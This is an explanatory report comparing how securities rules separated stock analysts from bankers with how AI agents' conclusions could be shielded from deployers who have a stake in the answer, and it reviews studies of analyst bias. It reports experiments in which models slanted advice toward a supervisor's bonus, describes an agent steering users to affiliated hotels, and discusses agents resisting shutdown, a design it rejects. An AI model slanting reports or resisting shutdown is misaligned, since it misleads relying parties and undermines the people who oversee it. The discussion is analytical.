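# Insulating AI agents' conclusions from the people who control their deployment: what securities research rules can teach

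## What does it mean to insulate an AI agent's conclusions from the people who deploy it?

An AI agent is a computer system, built on a language model, that carries out a task over many steps, such as gathering data, running an analysis and writing a report. Companies now use agents to judge, for example, whether a borrower is creditworthy or what a business is worth. The person who deploys the agent often stands to gain more from one answer than another. Insulating the agent's conclusions means arranging the work so that this person's interest does not shape what the agent reports.

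Stock research had a similar problem more than twenty years ago. A sell-side analyst works at a brokerage or investment bank and publishes share recommendations for its clients. The same bank may earn fees from the companies the analyst rates, by selling their new shares or advising them on mergers, and a harsh rating can lose the bank a deal. From 2002, US regulators tried to separate analysts from the bankers who bring in those fees. Twelve investment banks accepted further conditions in an enforcement settlement, the Global Settlement, in 2003 and 2004. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) agreed in December 2025 to end what remained of the settlement, subject to court approval, according to a memo by the law firm Simpson Thacher, *SEC Agrees to Terminate Remaining Undertakings Under the Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator,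 still imposes similar requirements. Its rule *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports* requires firms to have safeguards that keep analysts "insulated from the review, pressure or oversight" of people who might be biased.

### Agents, principals and relying parties

An agent runs on the same kind of language model as a chatbot. According to *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a chatbot returns text and waits for the next prompt, while an agent receives a goal and chooses its own steps, using outside tools and databases. Some agents pause for approval before each action, and others run a whole workflow unsupervised. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) cites a KPMG survey in which 51% of banks were piloting agents. At the bank BNY, "digital employees" have their own logins and a human manager, who trains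 them and gives them something like a performance review.

A principal is a person or organisation that an agent acts for and answers to. The term comes from economics and law, where an agent is anyone who acts for someone else, human or not. A principal-agent problem arises because the principal cannot watch everything the agent does, and the agent may have other aims. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, apply this to AI and find that it is often unclear who the principal is. The user gives the orders, but the model's developer, the platform or an advertiser may also have shaped the agent's behaviour without the user seeing it. They call these parties "shadow principals".

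AI companies use the same vocabulary. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on the model, and the users who talk to it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains a comparable ranking called the "chain of command". When instructions from OpenAI, developers and users conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher authority.

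Neither scheme gives a rank to someone who only reads the result. A relying party is someone, other than the user, who acts on the agent's conclusion, such as a board, an investor or a regulator. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards third parties in a conversation, though without representing their interests. But a relying party is usually not in the conversation and sees only the resulting document.

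### An acquisition

Suppose a company is considering buying a smaller rival for $400 million. Its finance chief, who will receive a bonus if the purchase goes through, has an AI agent assess the deal. She gives it the rival's accounts and her own team's forecasts, tells it what to examine, and gets back a report with a valuation and a recommendation. The board reads the report and votes.

The directors delegated the assessment to the finance chief, who delegated it to the agent. The board is her superior within the company but a third party to the agent, because Anthropic assigns roles by a person's place in the conversation and the directors have none. The company could give itself a place, for instance by having its IT staff attach standing instructions to every agent. If the finance chief sets up the agent herself, she is both operator and user.

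*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) describes experiments on a closely related case, in which a chief executive's bonus depended on an investment decision. The models' advice favoured the bonus more strongly when they reported to the chief executive than when they reported to the board or an auditor.

### Deployment power

The finance chief has several separate powers over the agent, which together make up deployment power. Most have a rough counterpart in a bank.

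| Power over an AI agent | Nearest power over a sell-side analyst |
|---|---|
| Choosing the agent and its underlying model | Hiring the analyst |
| Instructing it on the question, method and emphasis | Assigning coverage (which companies the analyst writes about) and supervising the work |
| Feeding it material | Talking to the analyst about the company or the deal |
| Rerunning it, with the same instructions or new ones | Reviewing a draft and sending it back |
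| Discarding its output | Refusing to approve a report for publication |
| Replacing it or switching it off | Firing the analyst, or cutting the research budget |
| No direct equivalent | Setting the analyst's pay |

The comparison between analysts and agents is weakest for reruns and pay. An analyst who is asked to change a draft remembers the original and can complain about the changes, and colleagues may have seen the original too. An agent can start each run with no memory of earlier ones, so the finance chief could collect ten assessments and nobody else would know there had been more than one. The comparison fails for pay because an agent draws no salary.

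People who can instruct an agent have more power over its conclusions than the table suggests. In OpenAI's scheme, truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that a user can override with an explicit instruction. OpenAI requires the instruction to be explicit to keep the change "transparent and legible". The user who typed the instruction can see the change, but the board can't, because it never sees the instruction.

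Anthropic's honesty rules leave a similar gap. They apply to sincere assertions, meaning claims the model puts forward as true in its own voice, and a persuasive essay written on request is not one. If the finance chief asks for the strongest case for buying the rival, Claude can write it without lying to her, since she knows what she asked for. But the directors may then receive the same pages under the heading "Assessment". Anthropic's separate principles on avoiding harm cover whether Claude should help with such a task, but Claude can apply them only if it has some idea of who will read the text and what they will take it for.

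### One person in two roles

The comparison with banks has a major weakness. In a bank, the banker who wants the deal and the manager who supervises the analyst can be different people, but an AI agent's user often both wants a particular outcome and supervises the agent.

The regulators relied on that difference. SEC's *Addendum A*, the list of undertakings in the Global Settlement, put research and investment banking in entirely separate reporting lines. The heads of the two units could report to the same person only if that person had no direct responsibility for investment banking. A bank has enough staff to fill both lines. In the acquisition, though, the finance chief is both the interested party and the agent's manager, and if the company takes the agent away from her without giving it to someone else, nobody is running it. A firewall, which stops an interested party from steering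 those who reach the conclusion, needs someone on each side, so the company would first have to find another person to manage the agent.

BNY's arrangement looks more like a bank's research department, since each digital employee has a designated manager. Whether that helps depends on who the manager is, because a manager with a stake in the answer is in the same position as the finance chief.

Even among securities firms, the full separation applies only above a certain size. FINRA exempts firms that, averaged over three years, managed ten or fewer investment banking deals a year and earned $5 million or less from them. At these firms, a banker may supervise an analyst and review the analyst's drafts, though the firm must still protect its analysts from pressure. Presumably a small firm lacks the people for two chains of command, and a finance chief with an agent has even fewer.

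FINRA's rule exists to promote research that reflects analysts' "truly held opinions", and analysts are people who can hold opinions. But the law treats software as an instrument of whoever uses it, as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out, so in law the acquisition report is probably just the finance chief's own document. If the directors read it as her argument, there seems to be nothing to insulate, because executives argue for deals all the time and directors know to discount what they hear. Insulation becomes relevant when the agent's name on the cover makes the report look like a second opinion. This is the same practical danger that So and Imas identify, in which a self-interested choice appears to have independent support.

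### Who bears the cost of a slant

If the finance chief instead owned the company outright and had no board to convince, an agent that flattered the deal would lead her to overpay with her own money. She would have every reason to want an honest answer, and her control over deployment would help her get one, since she could rerun the agent as a check or try a different model. The threats to her would be the shadow principals and sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Genasci Smith and colleagues are concerned with users in this position. They imagine an AI travel agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel and leaves out the cheaper, better-reviewed ones. They propose a legal duty of loyalty that would require the companies that develop and deploy agents to act in the user's best interests.

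Put the board back and loyalty to the user stops being a remedy. The slant now earns the finance chief her bonus, and the company pays for it. An agent that served her interests perfectly would make things worse. (One could reply that the company is the real user and the duty runs to it. But then somebody has to make the agent answer to the company, when the only person typing is the finance chief.)

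The securities rules deal with slants of this second kind, where someone other than the person in control relies on the conclusion. FINRA's definition of a research report excludes internal communications that do not go to current or prospective customers, and anything sent to fewer than fifteen people. This rule therefore does not stop a bank from having a rosy analysis written for its own private use.

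Read literally, those exclusions would also cover the finance chief's report, since it goes to perhaps ten directors inside the company. The rule itself therefore does not fit this case, but the directors resemble a bank's clients in that they depend on a conclusion and have no control over how it was reached. Directors can, however, question the finance chief in person, send the report back or hire their own adviser, while a client who reads a "buy" rating can do little of that. How much more protection a board needs is debatable, and probably depends on whether it uses those powers.

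The same text can also take on a different purpose within hours. The finance chief asks for a rough view for herself, likes it, and forwards it to the board. The agent may have had no way to predict that she would.

### Conclusions and actions

Insulating an AI agent's conclusions means protecting what it reports as true or advisable from the people who deploy it. This report does not consider insulating the agent's actions, which would mean that nobody could stop or correct it.

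Suppose the agent concludes that a $400 million bid is $60 million too high. If its conclusion is insulated, the finance chief cannot get it to tell the board that the price is fair. She can still halt the work, and the agent may not block the bid or keep running after she tells it to stop. Anthropic sets similar limits for Claude, which may disagree strongly and openly, and may decline to take part in something it finds abhorrent. It should not lie, sabotage or hide to prevent the people legitimately in charge from stopping or pausing it. Anthropic's reason is that people cannot yet verify whether a model's values and abilities are good enough to trust its judgement over theirs.

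Banks kept a comparable power over their analysts' work. A bank may stop covering a company, but FINRA requires it to notify its customers promptly and, where practicable, to issue a final report with a final rating.

That condition matters because someone who can shut the agent down can use that power to control what it reports. If the finance chief shuts it down whenever a draft turns against the deal, the board sees only drafts that favour the deal, even though she never altered a word. Building an agent that resists shutdown would be a terrible fix. Notifying the reader of a shutdown, on the bank model, would let her keep the power to stop the agent but prevent her from doing so secretly.

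This suggests testing whether a conclusion is insulated by changing only the user's stake while keeping the question and evidence fixed. The user might receive a bonus if the deal closes, no bonus, or a bonus if the company walks away, and the report that reaches the board should come out the same each time. So and Imas recommend a similar screen for companies that use AI advisers, in which the task stays constant while the supervisor's incentive varies. The test has to apply to the report the board receives, not just to the agent's output on a given run, because even an unbiased agent will fail if the finance chief runs it ten times and forwards the most favourable result.

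The report can sensibly change in response to her bonus, so "the same" needs qualifying. The bonus is evidence about the forecasts her team supplied, and a competent analyst who learned of it would trust those forecasts less and might value the rival lower. Insulation has to prevent the report from moving towards the answer that pays her.

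## What did the securities research rules require, and which still apply?

According to US regulators, bankers in the late 1990s used their power over stock analysts to win business. The first public evidence came in April 2002, when the New York Attorney General, Eliot Spitzer, released internal e-mails from Merrill Lynch. In them, the bank's internet analysts, led by Henry Blodget, derided shares they were urging customers to buy, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *The Merrill Lynch Settlement*. Merrill settled with Spitzer that May, paying a fine and agreeing that its bankers would have no direct role in setting analysts' pay. The SEC sued Merrill a year later. Its complaint, as summarised by NYU (2025), alleged that research on two internet companies broke the anti-fraud laws and that reports on five others contradicted the analysts' private views.

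When the wider investigation ended in 2003, Citigroup's brokerage, Salomon Smith Barney, received one of the three heaviest penalties, alongside Merrill and Credit Suisse First Boston. The New York Times reported that regulators accused analysts at all three firms of securities fraud for recommending shares they privately doubted. Citigroup's chairman, Sanford Weill, could no longer talk to his own stock analysts without a chaperone. *Scandal on Scandal*, in The Nation, mocked this condition as a gimmick. But a chairman has more power over an analyst than any banker does, and a rule that restricted only bankers would not have covered him.

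According to *Securities Research* (2012), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, investigators alleged that analysts across the industry helped bankers pitch for business and then promoted the resulting deals to investors. They also alleged that bankers influenced which companies analysts covered and evaluated analysts' performance, which affected their pay, and that banks implicitly promised favourable research to companies they hoped to win as clients. Analysts in this position hardly needed to be told which ratings would please the bankers who influenced their pay.

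### Rules for every firm and rules for twelve

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), industry bodies that regulated their own members under SEC oversight, wrote the first rules. In May 2002 the SEC approved NASD's new Rule 2711 and similar changes to NYSE Rule 472. Bankers could no longer supervise analysts or approve their reports, and firms could not offer favourable research to win business.

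Congress then gave these rules a statutory basis. Section 501 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a wide-ranging corporate fraud law passed in July 2002, required the SEC or the industry bodies to adopt rules on analysts' conflicts and specified some of what those rules had to contain. NASD and the NYSE amended their rules a year later to comply. Analysts could no longer take part in pitches, and firms could not retaliate against an analyst for unfavourable research on a banking client. In April 2005 the SEC approved a further ban on analysts joining road shows, the presentations where a company and its bankers market new shares to investors.

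Regulation Analyst Certification, which the SEC adopted in February 2003, requires individual analysts to certify that a report reflects their personal views and to disclose whether they were paid for those views.

The Global Settlement added stricter rules for the banks that regulators had accused. Ten banks, including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill, agreed to it in April 2003, and Deutsche Bank and Thomas Weisel Partners accepted substantially the same terms in 2004. The settlement cost the banks more than $1.4 billion in penalties and other payments. All twelve banks had to follow both the settlement and the industry-wide rules.

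NASD merged with the NYSE's regulatory arm in 2007 to form FINRA, which replaced the older industry rules with Rule 2241 in 2015. FINRA also wrote Rule 2242 for research on bonds and other debt. The settlement and the early industry rules had left out debt research, even though debt analysts faced similar pressure. GAO cites an analyst who covered the debt of Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. She testified that she had felt pressure from her superiors not to criticise Enron in public because it was an important banking client.

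Regulators disagreed about whether the settlement's stricter terms should apply to all firms. FINRA officials told GAO that the terms were a response to alleged misconduct, and would be costly and unfair for firms that had not been accused of any, especially small ones. SEC staff thought some of the terms could benefit all investors. They also noted that the sanctioned banks did the vast majority of US investment banking, and that some other firms followed the settlement voluntarily.

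### Barriers between bankers and analysts

The settlement banned all communication between bankers and analysts, with some exceptions. Under the chaperoning requirement, a banker could ask what an analyst thought of a possible deal or client only through the analyst's managers or with a lawyer or compliance officer in the room. Even with a chaperone, a banker could not use the conversation to have the analyst identify potential deals. Conversations unrelated to research or banking needed no chaperone.

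The settlement still let banks consult their analysts on whether to take on a deal. The committee that approved new share offerings could ask an analyst for an opinion with the deal's bankers present, but the analyst also had to have a chance to speak to the committee without them.

In 2009 the sanctioned banks, with the SEC's agreement, asked the court to drop the settlement terms that the industry rules now largely covered. In March 2010 the judge, William Pauley, approved every change but one. The exception would have let bankers and analysts discuss market and industry trends without a chaperone, as long as the analysts said only the kind of thing they might tell investors. Pauley found this "contrary to the public interest", presumably because a banker can make a preference clear in general talk about an industry without mentioning a deal.

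NASD at first let bankers read research before publication to check the facts, which the settlement did not permit. In 2005 staff at NASD and the NYSE recommended ending the practice because it raised doubts about the research's objectivity. Rule 2241 now bars bankers from reviewing drafts, except at firms exempt because they do little investment banking.

The settlement also required banks to keep their research and investment banking departments physically apart and to set up committees that excluded bankers and reviewed every rating change. A general clause barred banks from knowingly doing indirectly what the settlement prohibited them from doing directly. Bank staff also had to report any attempt to influence research for the sake of banking business.

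### Pay, budget and coverage

Under the settlement, only research managers and the bank's senior management could set an analyst's pay. They could consider the whole firm's results but could not base pay on investment banking revenue, even indirectly. A significant part of an analyst's pay had to depend on the accuracy of their work, which managers judged partly from customers' evaluations and independent surveys. The bank had to write down its criteria in advance.

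The court removed these terms in 2010 because NASD's rule for all firms covered similar ground. That rule prohibited pay based on a specific banking deal. It also required a committee with no bankers on it to approve each lead analyst's pay every year, considering how well the analyst's recommendations had matched share price movements. The committee could not count contributions to the banking business in the analyst's favour. Rule 2241 keeps the main elements of this system.

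Besides using pay, a bank could put pressure on its research department by cutting its budget or telling it to stop writing about a client. The settlement therefore excluded bankers from decisions about the research budget and which individual companies to cover. The industry rules had no equivalent of either restriction when GAO compared them with the settlement in 2012, though Rule 2241 later introduced versions of both. These two restrictions look more relevant to an AI agent than the rules on pay, since an agent has no salary.

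### Disclosure, certification and track records

According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 25-06* (2025), analysts must generally disclose their conflicts, and structural rules limit the conflicts that disclosure cannot manage. All firms have had to disclose conflicts in their reports since 2002. The 2003 amendments also required them to tell readers when the company under review is a client.

The most informative disclosure is probably the breakdown of the firm's ratings. Every report with a rating must state what percentage of the firm's ratings are "buy", "hold" and "sell", and what percentage of the companies in each group were recent investment banking clients. Readers can then see whether clients get better ratings than other companies, which they couldn't tell from a single rating.

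The sanctioned banks also had to print a warning on the first page of each report that the bank "does and seeks to do business with companies covered in its research reports". Every quarter, they had to publish their named analysts' ratings, price targets and earnings forecasts so that anyone could check how the predictions had turned out. The court ended the quarterly publication in 2010. The industry rules had a weaker substitute, a chart in each report of the company's share price over the period in which the firm had rated it. The chart helps a reader judge the firm's record on one company, but not compare analysts across many companies.

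Certification seems aimed at the problem the Merrill e-mails exposed. An analyst who derides a share in a private e-mail and then certifies that a favorable report on it is sincere has made a false statement, and the e-mail proves it. Certification does much less about analysts who have convinced themselves that the convenient view is right.

### Independent research

The settlement's remaining measure required each sanctioned bank, for five years, to offer its customers free research from at least three independent firms alongside its own conflicted reports. An independent consultant, not the bank, made the final decision about which research to buy. GAO reports that this requirement expired for most of the banks in July 2009. It never applied to other firms, and Rule 2241 contains no equivalent requirement.

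### The end of the settlement

Under the settlement, the SEC was expected to agree to change any term still in force after five years unless it thought the change would harm the public interest. The banks filed motions in June and December 2025 to end the remaining terms, relying partly on Rule 2241. The SEC consented on 5 December, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). The record at NYU shows that Judge Jennifer Rochon granted the request in the Merrill case on 16 December, and FINRA has since confirmed that the court approved the changes to the settlement.

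The table compares the main terms that lapsed with what Rule 2241 requires of firms in general.

| Settlement term until December 2025 | Rule 2241 |
|---|---|
| Chaperones for conversations about deals and possible clients | Information barriers or other safeguards, which may include chaperones |
| Physical separation of research and banking | The same general duty, with no explicit requirement for separate offices |
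| No input from bankers on the research budget | Senior managers who are not involved in banking set the budget |
| No input from bankers on which companies to cover | Limits on bankers' input, with the final decision left to research managers |
| Committee review of every change of rating | No equivalent |
| General warning on the first page | Disclosure of specific conflicts in each report |

Simpson Thacher expects this overlap to limit the practical effect of the change. The biggest difference is in communication between bankers and analysts. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the banks complained that the settlement had blocked harmless contact. For example, a banker could not ask an analyst for the dial-in details of a public call, or listen silently while an analyst spoke to a company's management.

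SEC Commissioner Uyeda (2025), in *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement*, gave two further reasons for ending the settlement. It came from an enforcement action, so the public never had the chance to comment on its terms as it would on a proposed rule. He also argued that the large drop in Wall Street research since 2004, particularly on small and medium-sized companies, was no coincidence. The evidence for this second claim is weak. FINRA notes that a 2022 SEC staff report listed the settlement among several possible causes of the decline in coverage of smaller companies but could not attribute the decline to any one of them. Another possible cause is a change in European rules that made investors pay for research separately from trading.

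### Levitt's objection and Cook's reply

Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC from 1993 to 2001, attacked the decision in The Wall Street Journal's *The SEC May Make Wall Street Analysts Corrupt Again* (2025). FINRA's chief executive, Cook, described Levitt's main concern as the loss of chaperoning in his reply, *Time to Move On*. Levitt cited an analyst who had improperly solicited business while several firms competed to handle a share offering. The analyst's firm was not one of the sanctioned banks, so the settlement's restrictions did not apply to it.

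Cook replied in January 2026 that Levitt's example supported the opposite conclusion. Analysts at several sanctioned banks had solicited business from the same company, so the settlement had not prevented the misconduct where it did apply. FINRA had punished both groups under its own rules. (The case is apparently the planned flotation of the retailer Toys "R" Us, over which FINRA reached settlements with a number of major banks in December 2014, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *FINRA Settles with Banks, Provides Views on Analyst Communications During Solicitation Period* (2015).)

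Cook argued more broadly that Rule 2241 reaches further than the settlement. The settlement covered twelve firms, several of which no longer exist, while the rule also covers more than 250 others. The rule deals with every material conflict that affects research, not just those from investment banking, and prohibits firms from giving research to favoured customers first. Firms can still use chaperones where they think the circumstances call for them. Cook added that the SEC and FINRA had brought research cases steadily since 2003, none of them under the settlement.

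Cook is right that a rule for all firms protects more investors than a settlement with a few. But he was defending his own organisation's rule, and some of his evidence is weaker than it looks. The misconduct in the 2014 case was soliciting a company, whereas chaperones were meant to police conversations between analysts and bankers. The lack of cases under the settlement could mean either that the settlement was redundant or that the banks obeyed it. GAO reported that the independent monitors the banks had to hire found that they were generally complying.

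Levitt's worry still has some merit because an outsider can check whether a compliance officer was on a call more easily than whether a bank's barriers are "reasonably designed". The latter is a matter of judgement, and the bank makes that judgement first. Chaperoning every call about a deal takes time and blocks some innocent conversations. That seems worthwhile where the temptation is strong, though perhaps not for a request for dial-in details.

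Two senior SEC officials, Jamie Selway and Keith Cassidy, sided with Cook and accused the settlement's defenders of preferring "nostalgia over progress". Lofchie's *SEC Directors Defend Expiration of Global Research Analyst Settlement* summarised their statement and argued for going further. Lofchie wrote that research benefits the market and the rules discourage firms from producing it, so regulators should cut back or abolish the restrictions on analysts' pay and on banks' choice of which companies to cover. Pay and coverage decisions were two of the ways bankers had influenced analysts before the rules.

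### Requests for lighter rules

FINRA had already requested comments on its research rules in 2025. It asked whether the disclosures were useful to investors, whether to exempt more firms, and whether it still needed "quiet periods", during which a bank may not publish research on a company whose shares it has just helped to sell.

In *Form Meets Function* (2025), SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, proposes replacing some of the specific disclosures with a standard notice that the firm may do business with the company or own its shares. Firms would add details only when they judged a conflict material. SIFMA argues that firms waste effort tracking down conflicts that their analysts do not know about. There is some logic to this, since an analyst can hardly favour a client without knowing that it is one. But the analyst's managers may know, and a notice that appears on every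 report would not show readers which reports involve a conflict.

SIFMA also wants to drop the duty to disclose whether an analyst's pay depends on banking revenue, arguing that the rules already forbid such pay. It wants firms to have more freedom over format, for example by replacing the mandatory share-price chart with an electronic link.

FINRA has not yet proposed any changes to its research rules. It held a roundtable on research in January 2026. As of its regulatory agenda of 12 October 2026, it was still gathering views, and none of its proposals then awaiting SEC approval concerned research. FINRA says it wants to streamline the rules "consistent with applicable statutes", so its changes would have to comply with section 501 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which only Congress can repeal. That section has already prevented one simplification of disclosure. In 2005 staff at NASD and the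 NYSE suggested letting firms put a prominent warning on the cover of a report and move the details of their conflicts to a website. According to GAO, FINRA later dropped the idea because the SEC interpreted the Act as requiring the disclosures in the report itself.

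## Did the reforms reduce biased recommendations?

The argument over loosening the research rules depends partly on what they achieved. After 2002, analysts at US brokerages issued "buy" ratings much less often, and the extra "buy" ratings for their employers' banking clients largely disappeared, at least at the banks that regulators had punished. There is much less evidence that analysts' forecasts became more accurate or that investors earned more by following their advice.

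### Measuring bias without knowing the right rating

Researchers who study stock analysts have to look for bias by comparing analysts with each other, because nobody knows what rating a share deserved on a given day. A "buy" on a share that later collapsed may have been an honest mistake. Researchers also can't have the same analyst rate the same share twice, once with a banking fee at stake and once without, which is roughly what So and Imas could do with AI models.

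Researchers usually start by turning ratings into numbers, from 5 for "strong buy" down to 1 for "strong sell". They measure each analyst's relative optimism by subtracting the median rating for the same share from the analyst's rating. This removes the effect of what all the analysts knew about the company, so a bank doesn't look biased merely because its clients are excellent businesses. They then compare the relative optimism of affiliated analysts, whose employers do banking business with the company, with that of unaffiliated ones.

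In a hypothetical example, five analysts rate a company before a reform. The affiliated analyst gives it a 5, and the four unaffiliated analysts give it 4, 4, 3 and 3. The median is 4, so the affiliated analyst's relative optimism is +1, while the others average −0.5. After the reform, in a worse market, the affiliated analyst gives the company a 3, and the others give it 3, 3, 2 and 2. The median is now 3, so the affiliated analyst's relative optimism has dropped to 0, while the others still average −0.5.

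| Invented ratings | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated analyst | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Average of four unaffiliated analysts | 3.5 | 2.5 | −1 |
| Affiliation gap | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The affiliated analyst's rating fell by two points, but the reform doesn't account for the whole drop, because the unaffiliated analysts' ratings also fell by one point. Difference-in-differences isolates an effect by subtracting the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group. Here the effect is −2 minus −1, or −1. Relative optimism gives the same result, since it fell by one point for the affiliated analyst and did not change for the others.

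The method assumes that the two groups' recommendations would have moved in parallel without the reform. If a collapsing market makes affiliated analysts lose more enthusiasm than other analysts do, the gap will narrow anyway and the reform will look more effective than it was.

A gap of zero doesn't prove that analysts are unbiased, because subtracting the median removes any optimism that all the analysts share. Unaffiliated analysts may be flattering companies that their banks hope to win as clients. Almost any analyst also has a reason to encourage buying, because trades earn the employer commission and far more investors can buy a given share than can sell it. A gap above zero may not be bias either, since a company might hire the bank whose analyst already liked its shares.

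Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?*, avoided these problems by looking at each firm's sources of revenue rather than at who its clients were. They used the accounts of 232 brokerages and banks to calculate what share of each firm's revenue came from investment banking and what share from trading commissions. An individual analyst has little influence over either figure. They matched these figures to 110,493 recommendations that 4,089 analysts issued between 1994 and 2003. The more a firm depended on either kind of revenue, the more favourable its analysts' ratings were.

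### How often analysts said "buy"

In *Buys, holds, and sells*, Barber, Lehavy and colleagues (2006) examined how ratings were distributed from January 1996 to June 2003. Their sample contained 438,000 recommendations on more than 12,000 companies from 463 banks and brokerages, according to the University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004). At the peak in 2000, 74% of ratings were "buy" and 2% were "sell". By the end of June 2003, 42% were "buy" and 17% were "sell".

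The sharpest change came in the second half of 2002, when NASD's Rule 2711 began to require firms to publish the breakdown of their ratings. In those six months "buy" ratings fell from 60% to 45% of the total, after falling 14 percentage points over the previous two years. "Sell" ratings rose from 5% to 14%. Lehavy thought the worsening economy and falling stock market probably explained part of the decline in "buy" ratings, but that the rule had also played an important role. The timing supports a role for the rule, though US share prices were also near the bottom of their slump that autumn.

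GAO reviewed ten academic studies of the reforms, six of which examined how optimistic recommendations were. Five of the six found fewer positive ratings after the reforms, more negative ones, or both. Barber and colleagues, for instance, found that "buy" ratings fell more sharply at the sanctioned banks than elsewhere. Clarke and colleagues, who followed ratings from November 2000 to December 2007, found that analysts at firms with investment banking business ended up issuing fewer "strong buy" ratings than independent analysts did. The sixth study, Boni (2005), found that analysts at the sanctioned banks became more optimistic after the settlement. It did not adjust for differences between analysts or other influences on their ratings, so its result probably deserves less weight.

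A firm can improve its published percentages without changing its opinion of any company by moving its weaker "buys" to "hold". There are signs that some firms did this. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that after the reforms optimistic ratings became rarer and more informative, meaning that share prices moved more when analysts issued them, while neutral and pessimistic ratings became more common and less informative. Investors would react less to a "hold" if the category now included companies that analysts mildly liked.

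The change was also far from complete. Birru, Gokkaya and colleagues (2020), in *Who Benefits from Analyst "Top Picks"?*, report that analysts have continued to rate more than half of the shares they cover as "buy" since the settlement. Their sample of firms differs from Barber and colleagues', so the percentages are not directly comparable, but the low of 42% in 2003 does not seem to have lasted.

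### The affiliation gap

How often analysts say "buy" depends on the market as well as on their conflicts of interest. The gap between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts' recommendations is a better measure of bias because both groups face the same market.

Kadan and colleagues compared analysts' ratings from before the reforms (November 2000 to August 2002) with ratings from after them (September 2002 to December 2004). They counted analysts as affiliated with a company they rated if their employer had recently underwritten its shares, meaning it had helped sell them to investors. Before the reforms, affiliated analysts were more likely than others to issue optimistic ratings. Afterwards, they were no more likely than others to do so, but they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ratings.

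If affiliated analysts gave "buy" ratings as often as other analysts and "sell" ratings less often, they were presumably giving more "holds". An analyst who thinks a client's shares are bad can rate them "hold", which offends the client less than "sell", though investors may take it to mean the same thing. Wang and Kadan described the rules as having "partially achieved their goal" in an earlier version of *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, which still seems fair.

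Guan, Lu and Wong (2012), in *Conflict-of-Interest Reforms and Investment Bank Analysts' Research Biases*, compared the years before the reforms (1998 to 2001) with the years after (2004 to 2007), treating 2002 and 2003 as a transition. Analysts at the sanctioned banks became less optimistic relative to other analysts. They issued fewer favourable and more unfavourable ratings than others did on the same shares, so the change was not only due to which companies they covered. Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017), in *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias*, also found a large drop in bias at the sanctioned banks, but not at others.

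Two other methods avoid sorting analysts into affiliated and unaffiliated. According to GAO, Chen and Chen (2009) compared recommendations from 1994 to 2005 with how much outside finance a company was raising and how much underwriting business it gave the analysts' employers. Both should have little or no effect on an honest rating. Before Rule 2711, companies that raised more finance or gave more underwriting business tended to receive more favourable recommendations. This relationship was weaker after the rule, but it persisted.

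The second method checks whether analysts' recommendations are consistent with their own earnings forecasts. Those forecasts can be used to estimate what a company's shares are worth, and if the estimate is high compared with the share price, the analyst ought to recommend buying. Barniv and colleagues (2009) applied this test to the period from January 1993 to May 2005. They found that analysts at first gave more favourable ratings to shares that looked expensive on their own forecasts, and favoured shares that looked cheap only after the reforms. The result depends on the assumption that the researchers' valuation model was roughly the same as the analysts'. It is still useful evidence, because a falling market alone wouldn't make analysts' ratings more consistent with their forecasts.

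Analysts' remaining reluctance to criticise clients plausibly comes from how they are paid. The rules still let firms base analysts' pay on overall profits, to which banking can contribute a great deal. Academics, institutional investors and state regulators told GAO that analysts therefore know a harsh rating could still cost them money. A consumer group argued that only a ban on combining research and banking in one firm would remove the conflict.

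### Forecast accuracy

Staff at NASD and the NYSE reviewed their own rules in 2005 and thought investors were benefiting from "more balanced and accurate research". The academic evidence that research became more balanced is stronger than the evidence that it became more accurate.

Guan and colleagues found that investment bank analysts' earnings forecasts became less accurate, on average, relative to other analysts' forecasts after the reforms. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri (2010) compared analysts' forecasts with the earnings companies later announced, and found that the forecasts were too high before the settlement but less so afterwards. These findings are compatible, because forecasts in general could have improved while those from the banks improved less.

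Agrawal and Chen suggest why the reforms might have changed recommendations more than forecasts. In a companion paper, they found that conflicts of interest affected analysts' long-term growth projections but not their short-term earnings forecasts. A company's next quarterly results will expose an inflated short-term forecast within weeks, but an analyst can always defend an inflated "buy" by saying that the market hasn't yet recognised the company's merits. So the short-term forecasts may have contained little bias for the rules to remove.

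This doesn't explain why the banks' forecasts got relatively worse. Perhaps talking to bankers had given analysts useful information as well as pressure, or perhaps good analysts left. Researchers who tracked star analysts at investment banks from 1995 to 2007 found that the proportion leaving rose from 5.1% before the regulations to 11.8% afterwards. Star analysts had depended most on banking revenue for their pay. Officials at an institutional money manager told GAO that research had become more independent but not necessarily better, which is roughly what one would expect if rules remove a distortion without adding skill.

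### Profit from following the advice

Three of the studies GAO reviewed tested whether recommendations became more profitable to follow. Chen and Chen's results suggested that they did after Rule 2711, but Guan and colleagues and Boni generally found no improvement.

The evidence on informativeness is similarly weak. Three of four studies in GAO's review found that investors reacted to changes in recommendations about as much as before the reforms, or less. One of the three, by Kadan and colleagues, found that recommendations became less informative overall, even though optimistic ratings became more informative. By contrast, Cliff (2007) used data from 1992 to 2005 and found stronger market reactions to both "buy" and "sell" ratings after Rule 2711.

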